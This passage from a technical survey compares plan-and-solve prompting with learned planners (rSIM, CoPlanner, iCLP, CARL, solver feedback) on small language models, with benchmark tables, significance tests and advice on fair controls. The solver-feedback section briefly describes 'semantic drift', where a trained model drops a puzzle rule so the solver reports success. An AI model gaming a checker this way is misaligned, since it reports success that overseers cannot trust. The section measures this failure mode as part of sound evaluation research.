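| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Average | 35.0 | 47.5 | 45.0 |
| Mean tokens per task | 1,500 | 4,300 | 2,900 |

Plan-and-solve did almost as well as chain-of-thought on average and used about a third fewer tokens, probably because a sketch of subgoals is shorter than free-form reasoning. More elaborate strategies did no better. Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial plans, used 32,300 tokens per task and did worse than direct answering for three of the four models.

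None of these models qualifies as small under the definition used here, because the providers do not disclose parameter counts. The nearest stand-ins are GPT-4o-mini and Flash-Lite, the cheaper model from each provider, and they benefited less from chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve than GPT-4o and Flash did. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 45 points with direct answers to 50 with chain-of-thought and 57.5 with plan-and-solve. Flash's lead over Flash-Lite grew from 20 to 40 to 42.5 across the same three prompts. A gain measured on a strong model may therefore greatly overstate the gain on a weak one.

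Plan-and-solve also changed how Flash-Lite failed. With direct prompting, its plans were executable on 45% of the solvable tasks but reached the goal on only 25%. With plan-and-solve, they were executable on 25% and reached the goal on 22.5%. The model wrote fewer legal plans that fell short of the goal and more plans that broke a rule along the way.

Plan-and-solve was also poor at recognizing impossible tasks. Across the four models, it recognized that a task was unsolvable in 1 of 40 attempts, compared with 2 for direct answers and 6 for chain-of-thought. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but a plausible reason for the result is that asking for 4 to 10 subgoals implies that the goal can be reached, as does the original instruction to devise a plan to solve the problem. If the test includes unsolvable puzzles, the prompt should say that "no solution" is an acceptable outcome.

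### Is the difference real?

GPT-4o solved 23 of the 40 tasks directly and 31 with chain-of-thought. Because both methods were tested on the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Chain-of-thought solved 9 tasks that direct answering failed, and failed 1 that direct answering solved. The two methods had the same outcome on the other 30 tasks, so those tasks don't help show which method is better.

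The exact McNemar test uses only the 10 tasks on which the methods disagree. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip. The chance that ten flips split 9 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 22 / 1,024 ≈ 0.02

The 1 is the number of ways to get no losses, the 10 is the number of ways to get exactly one, and the factor of 2 covers both directions. An ordinary test of two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.06, but it would ignore the pairing by treating the results as two separate samples of 40.

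The p = 0.02 result is significant by the usual standard, but it is one of 20 comparisons that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made, testing five strategies against direct answering on four models. If none of the strategies had any effect, and each test independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

The researchers therefore applied the Holm correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The smallest p-value was 0.02, so no gain passed. Two other gains had looked significant before the correction: GPT-4o-mini with chain-of-thought (6 tasks gained, none lost, p = 0.03) and Flash with plan-and-solve (10 gained, 2 lost, p = 0.04).

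Passing the 0.0025 threshold with 40 tasks is very hard. A method that loses no tasks has to gain at least 10, which is 25 points. A method that loses one task has to gain at least 13, for a net gain of 30 points. If a prompt truly fixes 25% of all tasks like these and breaks 5%, its real gain is 20 points, but an experiment with 40 tasks would detect that gain only about 15% of the time.

The failure to pass is weak evidence that the prompts don't work, because the results are compatible with both no effect and gains of 15 or 20 points for some models. A paper that reports "no significant difference between the planner and plan-and-solve" on a few dozen tasks leaves the same uncertainty.

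An evaluator who generates puzzles with a program can avoid most of this problem by generating more puzzles. For a prompt that fixes 15% of tasks and breaks 5%, a single comparison needs about 155 tasks to have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05. With the threshold corrected for 20 comparisons, it needs about 300. The evaluator can also make fewer comparisons, such as one planner against one prompt on one model, as long as they choose these before seeing any results.

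These tests account only for variation between tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran each combination once, at temperature 0, so their p-values do not reflect how much the scores would change if the prompt were reworded.

### Llama 2 with retrieved documents

Results on open-weight models vary even more than those on closed ones. In *Towards Understanding Retrieval Accuracy and Prompt Quality in RAG Systems*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested prompts to which a search program had added documents related to the question. They used Llama 2 13B for question answering and the related CodeLlama 13B for programming, both slightly larger than the models considered here. The table gives accuracy in percent.

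| Task | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual) | 55.9 | 54.2 | 40.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual) | 82.5 | 81.0 | 57.6 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 44.3 | 42.6 | 25.9 |
| CoNaLa (code) | 21.4 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| DS1000 (code) | 13.4 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| PNE (code) | 55.7 | 43.1 | 35.9 |

Plan-and-solve did worse than chain-of-thought on all six tasks. The gap on CoNaLa is only about two problems, but the factual question sets have 2,000 questions each, so the losses there are not noise.

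Zhao and colleagues report a pair of percentages for each prompt, and the pairs are easy to read backwards. For plan-and-solve on TriviaQA, 28.4% is the share of questions that only the plain prompt answered correctly, and 3.5% is the share that only plan-and-solve did. Planning therefore lost about 570 questions and gained about 70.

The loss is more striking because a reply counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, which should favor a method that writes more and mentions more candidates. The model may have run out of space, since Llama 2 can handle only about 4,000 tokens in total and the retrieved documents use up part of that. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that instructions without examples can overwhelm weaker models. Solved examples did help CodeLlama on CoNaLa, where few-shot chain-of-thought reached 41.7%.

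The loss mostly disappeared with stronger, closed models and sometimes became a gain. On HotpotQA, plan-and-solve beat chain-of-thought by 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini. When a simpler keyword search supplied the documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 88.9% on TriviaQA with plan-and-solve and 83.4% with chain-of-thought. The lenient scoring may account for some of that lead.

The Llama 2 results are weak evidence about constrained puzzles. Factual questions mostly require finding the answer in a document, which a plan does little to help. The models also date from 2023, and newer small models tend to gain more from written reasoning, at least on mathematics.

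### Llama 3.1 8B on multi-step tasks

A newer paper, *ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026), compared three ways of starting Llama 3.1 8B's reply: with nothing, with "Let's think step by step", or with a sentence almost identical to the PS prompt. For each problem, they sampled 61 replies and took the most common answer. The model was free to reason when the start was empty, so those results are not a direct-answer baseline.

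In the letter tasks, the model takes one letter from each word and joins them. For example, the second-to-last letters of "chair", "lemon", "table" and "cloud" give "iolu". MoreHopQA questions require combining several pieces of evidence. In the other three tasks, the model reads a long story and has to identify a murderer, say where a character would look for an object, or assign people to jobs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

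| Task | Empty start | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 56.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Object placement | 49.2 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Team allocation | 35.2 | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| MoreHopQA | 59.3 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Last letters, 4 words | 74.8 | 67.6 | 80.0 |
| Last letters, 6 words | 50.0 | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| Second-to-last letters, 4 words | 9.6 | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Second-to-last letters, 6 words | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
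| Average | 42.3 | 43.5 | 48.6 |

Plan-and-solve did at least as well as chain-of-thought on all eight tasks, but most of its 5.1-point average lead comes from the two letter tasks with four words. On the other six tasks, it led by 0 to 2.8 points. On MoreHopQA, for example, it answered four more of the 150 questions correctly. Team allocation is the closest of these six tasks to a constraint puzzle, and plan-and-solve led by only 2 points on it.

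The letter tasks suit a plan unusually well because the same short procedure solves every problem, and the model mostly has to apply it to each word without skipping one. In ordering puzzles, the model also has to choose which rule to use first and keep track of the orders it has eliminated.

The same sentence can lower accuracy in models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a larger open-weight model, solved 95.2% of the second-to-last-letter problems with four words when its reply had no prescribed opening, 81.6% with the chain-of-thought opening and 40.0% with the plan-and-solve opening. Ahmadnia and Caragea point out that a prescribed opening can override the way a model would otherwise reason.

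In their tests, Qwen3, another larger model, got identical scores with thinking mode on and off when given either opening, so the opening apparently made it skip its built-in reasoning. On the same letter task in thinking mode, it scored 92.4% with an empty start and 86.8% with the plan-and-solve opening. To combine the prompt with thinking mode, an evaluator should put the sentence in the user's message and check that the thinking text still appears.

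Ahmadnia and Caragea also tested whether a model should keep to its first plan. In their method, the model lists questions that would help solve the problem, answers the first, and then writes a new list based on that answer. In a simplified version, it writes the list once and works through it in order. Both versions begin the final answer with the plan-and-solve sentence and take the most common answer from several attempts.

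On the three tasks in this test (murder mysteries, MoreHopQA, and second-to-last letters of four words), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.0% with ordinary plan-and-solve, 45.2% with the fixed list, and 56.0% when it revised the list after each answer. The differences were again largest on the letter task, where it scored 28.8% with ordinary plan-and-solve, 10.0% with the fixed list, and 41.2% with the revised list. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the fixed list can run out early and leave fewer answers to vote on. But the results suggest that a small model can do worse with a separate plan that it has to follow to the end than with a single reply.

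## Comparing the prompts with a learned planner

A learned planner is trained to choose a good next step given the work so far. A prompt can produce similar behavior without that training, as when Ahmadnia and Caragea had Llama 3.1 8B revise its questions after each answer.

Some learned planners are models trained to steer another model, as in rSIM. Others are single models trained to write a plan and then carry it out. Their output is much like a reply to a plan-and-solve prompt, but training has changed their weights. A single model can also learn to represent a plan with a few special tokens before each step instead of writing it out in words.

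In every case, a gain over a prompt may come from better planning, from other effects of the training, or from extra computation.

### Training a planner and a reasoner together

The planner in rSIM, which Chen and colleagues released in December 2025, has nine strategies, including five not yet mentioned: deliberative thinking, summarization, prioritization, continuation and sub-planning. The researchers wrote a short prompt for each strategy.

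The planner reads the question and the solution so far before every step. An added layer turns its internal state into nine scores, and the planner writes no text. The program passes the prompt for the highest-scoring strategy to the reasoner, which writes one step and ends it with a blank line. The loop repeats until the planner picks termination.

The procedure depends on blank lines between steps, so Chen and colleagues first fine-tune the reasoner on 1,000 of its own MATH solutions. They keep only solutions with the right layout and a wrong answer, so that the reasoner learns the layout without seeing correct solutions.

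Both models then learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The pair makes 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one has −0.58, so training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the models learn nothing from that question. This often happens with a small model that rarely succeeds.

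The planner's reward favors correct answers, proper termination and varied strategies. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the planner solves the talk puzzle by choosing decomposition, validation and termination. It earns 1 for the answer and 1 for terminating, and loses 0.33 because each strategy makes up a third of its choices, for a total of 1.67. If it reaches the same answer by choosing validation four times and never terminating, it earns 1 for the answer but loses 1 for not terminating and 1 for using only one strategy, for a total of −1.

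Training both models equally from the start caused problems. A wrong answer does not show whether the strategy or its execution was at fault, and the updates to the two models can work against each other. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two objectives with a weight λ:

total objective = λ × planner's objective + (1 − λ) × reasoner's objective

λ is 0.7 in the first stage, so that training mostly improves the planner, and 0.3 in the second, so that it mostly improves the reasoner.

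### Scores with prompts and with the planner

The table gives accuracy in percent for the Llama models. A "prompted" planner is a model instructed to choose the strategies but not trained to do so. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and TheoremQA has questions that require applying a theorem. The 70B model is far larger than the small models considered here.

| Reasoner | Method | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | TheoremQA |
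|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 30.6 | 44.4 | 21.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PS+ | 28.2 | 43.7 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Prompted 3B planner | 27.4 | 42.6 | 16.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Prompted 70B planner | 33.3 | 46.9 | 22.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | rSIM, trained 1B planner | 57.0 | 83.9 | 30.8 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | rSIM, trained 3B planner | 61.5 | 86.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
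| Llama 3.2 3B | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 48.0 | 77.7 | 30.1 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PS+ | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.0 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompted 3B planner | 46.4 | 77.1 | 28.5 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompted 70B planner | 55.5 | 81.8 | 31.8 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 77.0 | 90.5 | 68.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plan-and-solve | 78.3 | 90.9 | 70.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted 70B planner | 84.0 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 38.6 |
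| Llama 3.3 70B | Plug-in 1B planner | 83.2 | 91.7 | 71.8 | 39.0 |

PS+ never beat zero-shot chain-of-thought on the two small models. On MATH, rSIM improves the 1B model by 28.8 points over PS+ but by 26.4 over chain-of-thought, so comparing it only with PS+ would overstate the gain. An evaluator should run both prompts and use the better one as the baseline.

A prompted planner helped the small reasoners only when it was much larger than they were. A 3B planner lowered the 1B model's MATH score by 3.2 points, while a 70B planner raised it by 2.7. The 70B planner raised the 3B model's score by 7.5 points, perhaps because a stronger reasoner follows good advice more reliably.

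The abstract claims that Qwen2.5-0.5B with rSIM significantly outperforms Qwen2.5-14B, but the paper's results contradict this. On MATH, the 0.5B model scored 40.9% with a 0.5B planner and 45.2% with a 7B planner, while the 14B model scored 55.6% with chain-of-thought alone.

### What the 26-point gap contains

The rise from 30.6% to 57.0% on MATH combines at least three changes. Reinforcement learning trained the planner, and it also rewarded the reasoner for correct answers, which can improve a model without any planner. The trained system also does more computation, since the planner runs before every step and its instructions take up space in the prompt.

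The plug-in result for the 70B model isolates the planner's effect better, because the reasoner had no additional training. The trained 1B planner raised the 70B model's MATH score from 77.0% to 83.2%. This 6.2-point gain nearly matches the 7.0 points from a prompted planner with 70 times as many parameters, which suggests that training taught the small planner something useful. This result does not show how much the planner contributed to the 1B model's 26.4 points, because a weaker reasoner may benefit less from the same instructions.

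The comparison lacks a score for the 1B model after reinforcement learning without a planner. Chen and colleagues tried this with GRPO, but the training did not converge. Their table labels the 1B results as joint training, while one passage describes them as needing no extra training. If the reasoner had no extra training, the planner and the extra computation would account for the whole gain.

*iCLP* (Chen and Niu, 2026), by two of the three researchers behind rSIM, provides the missing results for Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO and no planner. The two papers report identical chain-of-thought scores on MATH, so they appear to use the same test. The table combines their results, in percent.

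| Method on MATH | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 19.5 | 49.8 |
| Plan-and-solve (PS+ for the 0.5B model) | 17.2 | 49.6 |
| rSIM with a 0.5B planner | 40.9 | 60.9 |
| rSIM with a 7B planner | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| GRPO without a planner, from *iCLP* | 49.6 | 83.7 |

On these figures, ordinary reinforcement learning beat rSIM by 4.4 points for the 0.5B model and 19.9 points for the 7B model. But the rSIM paper reports that GRPO without a planner did worse than rSIM at every size, and that the 0.5B GRPO run collapsed. Different training settings may explain the conflict. The planner-free baseline is too unstable to support a claim that the planner improves on ordinary training.

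### Controls for a fair comparison

Four additional tests would separate the causes of a gain like rSIM's:

- Train the reasoner on the same problems, with the same rewards and number of steps, but without a planner. The difference between this model and the full system estimates what the planner adds. The planner-free run needs as much tuning as the full one, or a poor learning rate could look like a benefit of planning.
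- Attach the trained planner to a frozen reasoner, one whose weights do not change. This measures the planner's effect on a model that has not learned to work with it.
- Give the prompts the same amount of computation. On MATH, Qwen2.5-0.5B used an average of 222 tokens per question with chain-of-thought, 328 with PS+ and 780 with rSIM and a 7B planner. The rSIM budget would pay for three chain-of-thought replies and a majority vote.
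- Test every method on tasks that were not in the training data. A planner trained on four-talk puzzles should also face eight talks, a logic grid and an exam-card schedule.

Equal token counts do not mean equal compute if the planner is larger than the reasoner, because the planner uses more compute per token. The 0.5B reasoner with a 7B planner scored 45.2% on MATH, while the 7B model alone with chain-of-thought scored 49.8%. Someone who can run the 7B planner could use it to answer the question instead. On MMLU-Pro and TheoremQA, however, the pair beat the 7B model by 3.9 and 2.7 points.

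A hypothetical result on ordering puzzles shows how the first two controls work together. Suppose a small model solves 30% of the puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 50% after training without a planner. With a trained planner, it solves 38% if its own weights are frozen and 57% if it is trained too. The planner adds 8 points for the frozen model and 7 for the trained one, while training the model adds about 20. Reporting only the first and last scores would make the planner appear responsible for all 27 points.

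Another useful control is a stronger prompt. Chen and colleagues removed one strategy at a time from the trained system with the 0.5B reasoner and 7B planner. Its MATH score fell from 45.2% to 36.9% without self-reflection, to 42.8% without decomposition, and to 44.8% without sub-planning. The planner had trained with all nine strategies and used its second choice when one was removed, so the drops do not measure each strategy's value exactly. Still, the system seems to depend more on reviewing its work than on dividing it up. A prompt that tells the model to review each step may therefore be a stronger baseline than PS+, which mostly asks for a plan and careful arithmetic.

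### A frozen reasoner and a random planner

CoPlanner comes closest to isolating the choice of strategy. In *Cooperative Strategic Planning Enhances Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) kept Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B frozen and trained only a small network that picks one of ten strategies, such as deduction, elimination or reflection. The language model turns the strategy into a hint for the problem, and the reasoner follows it. They used at most two rounds of hints because more rounds lowered accuracy.

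The controls include a planner that picks strategies at random, with the same kind of hints and extra calls as CoPlanner but no learning. The table gives accuracy in percent on LogiQA and on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include ordering three, five or seven objects.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: LogiQA | Llama 3 8B: BIG-Bench Hard | Mistral 7B: LogiQA | Mistral 7B: BIG-Bench Hard |
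|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.3 | 44.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 45.8 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 37.5 |
| Random planner | 42.9 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Planner prompted with chain-of-thought | 45.3 | 41.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| CoPlanner | 54.2 | 50.1 | 44.3 | 40.7 |

With Llama 3 8B, CoPlanner's learned planner scored 11.3 points higher than a random planner on LogiQA, but only 1.5 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard. The random planner did worse than direct answering on LogiQA, so the extra model calls do not explain CoPlanner's gain there.

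The CoPlanner abstract reports relative improvements of 9.94% and 3.09% over the previous best method, or 4.9 and 1.5 percentage points. The LogiQA test had only 203 questions, so 4.9 points is a difference of ten correct answers. If CoPlanner got 30 questions right that direct answering got wrong, and got 20 wrong that direct answering got right, the paired test described earlier would give p ≈ 0.20. CoPlanner beat the best alternative on LogiQA with both models, which makes a real but small advantage more plausible. The paper did not test plan-and-solve.

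### Plans trained into one model

A separate planner requires running two models, or one model in two roles. *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) instead trains a single model to produce the plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, writes five plans for each GSM8K and MATH training problem, and a verifier scores them. Only plans that score at least 80 and lead to the correct answer enter the training set. One version of the model learns to write the plan, its execution and the answer. Another learns to write only the plan, which the original model then carries out.

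The reinforcement-learning version uses GRPO with two rewards. A correct answer earns 2, and the plan earns between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the Gemini plan, as judged by Gemini. A correct answer with an unusual plan therefore earns at least 2, while a wrong answer earns at most 1. This makes the answer matter more than the plan, but it also penalizes good plans that differ from Gemini's.

*PLAN-TUNING* compares these models with models fine-tuned on reasoning chains and with ordinary GRPO, which are better controls than an untrained model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, and used reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3-4B. The paper's reported gains are inconsistent. The abstract reports an average improvement of about 7% across GSM8K and MATH, while the introduction reports about 7% on GSM8K and 20% on MATH. Both report about 10% on OlympiadBench and 12%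 on AIME, two harder mathematics tests not in the training data. Training on GSM8K and MATH together lowered performance, which suggests that a larger and more varied set of plans does not always help.

### Plans that are never written out

A written plan uses tokens, and one wrong word can cause errors in later steps. In iCLP, Chen and Niu replace the written plan with a code. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, first solves each training problem in up to 20 ways and summarizes a plan for every step. A second network learns to compress each plan into six entries from a shared list of 2,048. Chen and Niu then fine-tune the small model on solutions in which six special tokens come before every step. On the talk puzzle, the model would produce six tokens that mean something like "combine the most restrictive pair" and then write the step about B and C in ordinary words.

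The codes made the plans cheaper. The table gives the average number of tokens per question, including the prompt.

| Method | MATH, 0.5B | MATH, 7B | TheoremQA, 0.5B | TheoremQA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 221.6 | 246.9 | 250.3 | 291.2 |
| Plan-and-solve (PS+ for 0.5B) | 327.5 | 357.2 | 367.5 | 390.6 |
| iCLP | 250.3 | 300.6 | 200.7 | 270.2 |

On MATH, the 0.5B model used 24% fewer tokens with iCLP than with PS+, but 13% more than with chain-of-thought. The 7B model used 16% fewer with iCLP than with PS, but 22% more than with chain-of-thought. iCLP used fewer tokens than chain-of-thought only on TheoremQA, and the 7B figure there is uncertain because the paper's text gives 370.2 instead of 270.2.

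Accuracy on MATH also rose, from 49.8% to 74.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.5% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. GRPO without plans scored higher, at 83.7% and 49.6%, but iCLP beat it on programming problems.

Chen and Niu list plan-and-solve among their baselines, but the baseline they test for accuracy is a model fine-tuned on solutions with a written plan before each step. It scored 57.4% on MATH at 7B, and compressing the plans added 16.9 points. This comparison is a reasonable test of the codes, but it doesn't evaluate the plan-and-solve prompt, which needs no training. It also lacks a model fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek solutions without any plans, which would show how much of the improvement comes from good solutions alone.

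### Rewarding attention to the constraints

Mathematics problems have few explicit rules to obey, so the results above are indirect evidence about puzzles like the four talks. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on planning tasks and rewarded them for taking the constraints into account. The reward has two parts:

R = R_task + α × R_constraint

R_task is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise. R_constraint compares the probability of the model's reply given the whole problem with the probability of the same reply when the constraints are missing. Suppose the model writes A, D, B, C with probability 0.6 when the prompt includes the three rules, and 0.04 when the prompt only asks it to order four talks. The logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.6 / 0.04) ≈ 2.7. If the model ignored the rules, the probabilities would be equal and the logarithm would be zero. R_constraint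 is the average of this logarithm over the model's replies, which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.001.

R_constraint measures whether the rules influence the reply, so a model that reliably broke every rule would also score well on it. Training therefore still needs the task reward. Unlike the task reward, R_constraint varies even when every attempt fails. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught Qwen3-1.7B nothing about Blocksworld because the model's attempts earned no task reward, while CARL produced gradual improvement.

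The table gives results for three tests. In TravelPlanner, a model must write an itinerary that meets conditions such as a budget or a preferred cuisine, and the score is the share of itineraries that meet all of them. T-Eval compares a model's plans for using software tools with reference plans and scores them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training | Blocksworld | TravelPlanner | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
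| Qwen3-8B | None | 31.2 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.8 | 45.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | CARL | 77.2 | 56.1 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 1.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42.0 | 5.6 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | CARL | 52.6 | 11.7 | 87.5 |

Ordinary training, without a planner, accounts for most of CARL's gains. CARL raised Qwen3-8B's Blocksworld score by 46.0 points, and ordinary training raised it by 42.6. On TravelPlanner, the gains were 53.9 and 42.8 points. The 3.4-point difference on Blocksworld is 17 of 500 problems, which alone would be weak evidence that the planner helps. But CARL also beat ordinary training with the other base model and with two other training algorithms, by 3.2 points with one algorithm and 2.4 with the other.

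Qi and colleagues also tested whether extra computation could replace the new reward. Doubling the number of attempts per question from 8 to 16 raised the Blocksworld score of ordinary training from 73.8% to 75.0% but made each step 66% slower. With 8 attempts, CARL reached 77.2%, and its steps were 10% slower than ordinary training's. When they removed the goal instead of the constraints from the comparison prompt, accuracy fell to 70.4%, which supports the claim that attention to the constraints in particular helps.

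The comparison with prompts is much weaker because Qi and colleagues tried three elaborate prompting methods only on GPT-4o, a closed model. The best scored 52.0% on Blocksworld and 11.7% on TravelPlanner. CARL's 77.2% and 56.1% come from a different model, so the difference does not show how well Qwen3-8B would have done with a good prompt.

### Learning from a solver

A small model can also write a PDDL description of the task and leave the search for a plan to a classical planner. LLM+P does this with prompting alone. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write better descriptions without human-written examples.

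One model plays three roles. The Actor writes a description, and the Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed. If the solver fails, the Editor uses the error message to repair the description, up to five times. The Actor's reward is 1 if the solver accepts its first description, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. The Editor's reward is 1 for eventual success, minus 0.1 for every repair, so success after two repairs gives 0.8.

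The solver can reward an inaccurate description of the puzzle. If the model leaves the rule about D out of its description of the talk puzzle, the solver may return A, B, C, D and report success, although that answer breaks the missing rule. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic drift and measure it with a separate checker that compares the description with the original task and plays no part in training.

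The table gives success rates in percent on four PlanBench domains. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with renamed objects and actions. All methods used Qwen2.5-7B and at most six solver calls per task. The methods without repair could submit six candidates. The "Faithful" column counts only solutions that also preserved the original task.

| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics | Gripper | Average | Faithful average |
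|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 31 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 16 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| LLM+P | 80 | 32 | 20 | 7 | 34.8 | 27.1 |
| Prompted repair with solver errors | 85 | 43 | 36 | 35 | 49.8 | 37.5 |
| Trained with solver feedback | 98 | 71 | 58 | 56 | 70.8 | 66.3 |

The strongest prompting method, repair with solver errors, reached 37.5% on the faithful measure, 28.8 points below the trained model. This comparison is fair in terms of the model and the number of solver calls. The paper's main comparison is less fair because it sets the trained Qwen model against LLM+P on GPT-4o. This made little difference, since LLM+P averaged 35.5% on GPT-4o and 34.8% on Qwen.

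Reinforcement learning that rewarded only solver success scored 25.6% on the faithful measure, below the LLM+P prompt, and 35.7% of its accepted solutions had drifted from the task. The full method cut drift to 6.4%, which suggests the extra roles matter, although the evidence about each role is inconsistent. The Actor and Editor without the Judge solved 0% of Mystery Blocksworld in one test, but the system without the Judge has a faithful score of 13% in another set of results.

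The solver does the planning, and Qwen2.5-7B has to understand the task well enough to describe it, so these scores do not show that the model can plan. Someone whose application can run a solver should compare this method with LLM+P and prompted repair. Chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve are the right baselines only if the model must produce the plan by itself.

### Transfer to new domains

CARL's improvements barely carried over to new tasks. Qi and colleagues took the models trained on Blocksworld and tested them on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home. Qwen3-8B solved 21.9% before training, 18.8% after ordinary training and 21.1% after CARL. On an online-shopping task, the rates were 0.8%, 0.8% and 1.6%. The model trained on TravelPlanner satisfied more constraints on TripCraft, a more realistic travel benchmark, but it produced a fully valid itinerary only 1.1% of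 the time, up from 0.0%. Qi and colleagues' description of this as robust generalization is generous.

Zhang and colleagues report much better transfer. After training on PlanBench, their model scored 90% on ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, 48% on trip planning and 40% on calendar scheduling, compared with 66%, 8% and 34% for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought. The calendar difference is about the size of the reported uncertainty, nearly 5 points on each score, but the other two differences are large. However, without scores for Qwen2.5-7B before this training, we cannot tell how much of the performance came from the training.

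rSIM's planner transferred partly. Chen and colleagues trained planners on MATH and attached them to other models, which then improved on general-knowledge and programming questions. But when they trained the planners further on programming tasks, HumanEval scores, which measure code-writing, rose by another 17.0 to 24.4 points. MATH-only training had therefore left much of the possible gain on code unrealized. The extra training changed MATH scores by 1.2 points or less and did not improve AIME at all.

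iCLP's results depend on how close the training problems are to the test problems. Training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH raised its AIME 2024 score from 3.3% to 20%, a gain of only five problems out of 30. Training it on GSM8K instead left its AIME score unchanged and raised its MATH-500 score from 42.4% to 46.2%.

None of the rSIM, CoPlanner or iCLP experiments tested a planner on a classical planning task with a validator. Anyone evaluating one of these planners on ordering puzzles or Blocksworld should treat the task as an unseen domain, where the published gains may not hold.

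### How fair the baselines are

The size of a reported gain depends heavily on what the system is compared with. The table shows each system's gain, in percentage points, over the prompted model and over the closest available control. The prompted model uses chain-of-thought, except in the comparison with CARL, where it uses the benchmark's standard prompt.

| System | Model and test | Gain over the prompted model | Gain over the closest control | Control |
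|---|---|---|---|---|
| rSIM, 7B planner | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 14.0 | −19.9 | GRPO without a planner, from *iCLP* |
| CoPlanner | Llama 3 8B, LogiQA | 8.4 | 11.3 | Random planner |
| CoPlanner | Llama 3 8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 2.6 | 1.5 | Random planner |
| iCLP | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 24.5 | 16.9 | Fine-tuning on written plans |
| CARL | Qwen3-8B, TravelPlanner | 53.9 | 11.1 | Same training without the constraint reward |
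| Solver feedback | Qwen2.5-7B, PlanBench (faithful) | 54.7 | 28.8 | Prompted repair with solver errors |

The controls test different things, so the rows do not rank the systems. CoPlanner and CARL have the cleanest designs, because each changes one thing and holds the rest nearly constant. The solver-feedback study has the most careful controls for computation. *PLAN-TUNING* also makes a fair comparison by training its baselines, although its plans come from a much stronger model.

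rSIM has the weakest attribution but the most useful prompt baselines. It is the only one of these systems whose paper gives accuracy for both zero-shot chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve on the same small models. For a reader who wants to know whether to train a planner or write a better prompt, that is the comparison that matters, and PS+ lost to chain-of-thought in it.

None of these studies ran the reasoner trained without a planner on the plan-and-solve prompt, which would take little compute. If that reasoner matched the full system, the prompt would make the separate planner model unnecessary.

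## Deciding whether a gain shows latent capability

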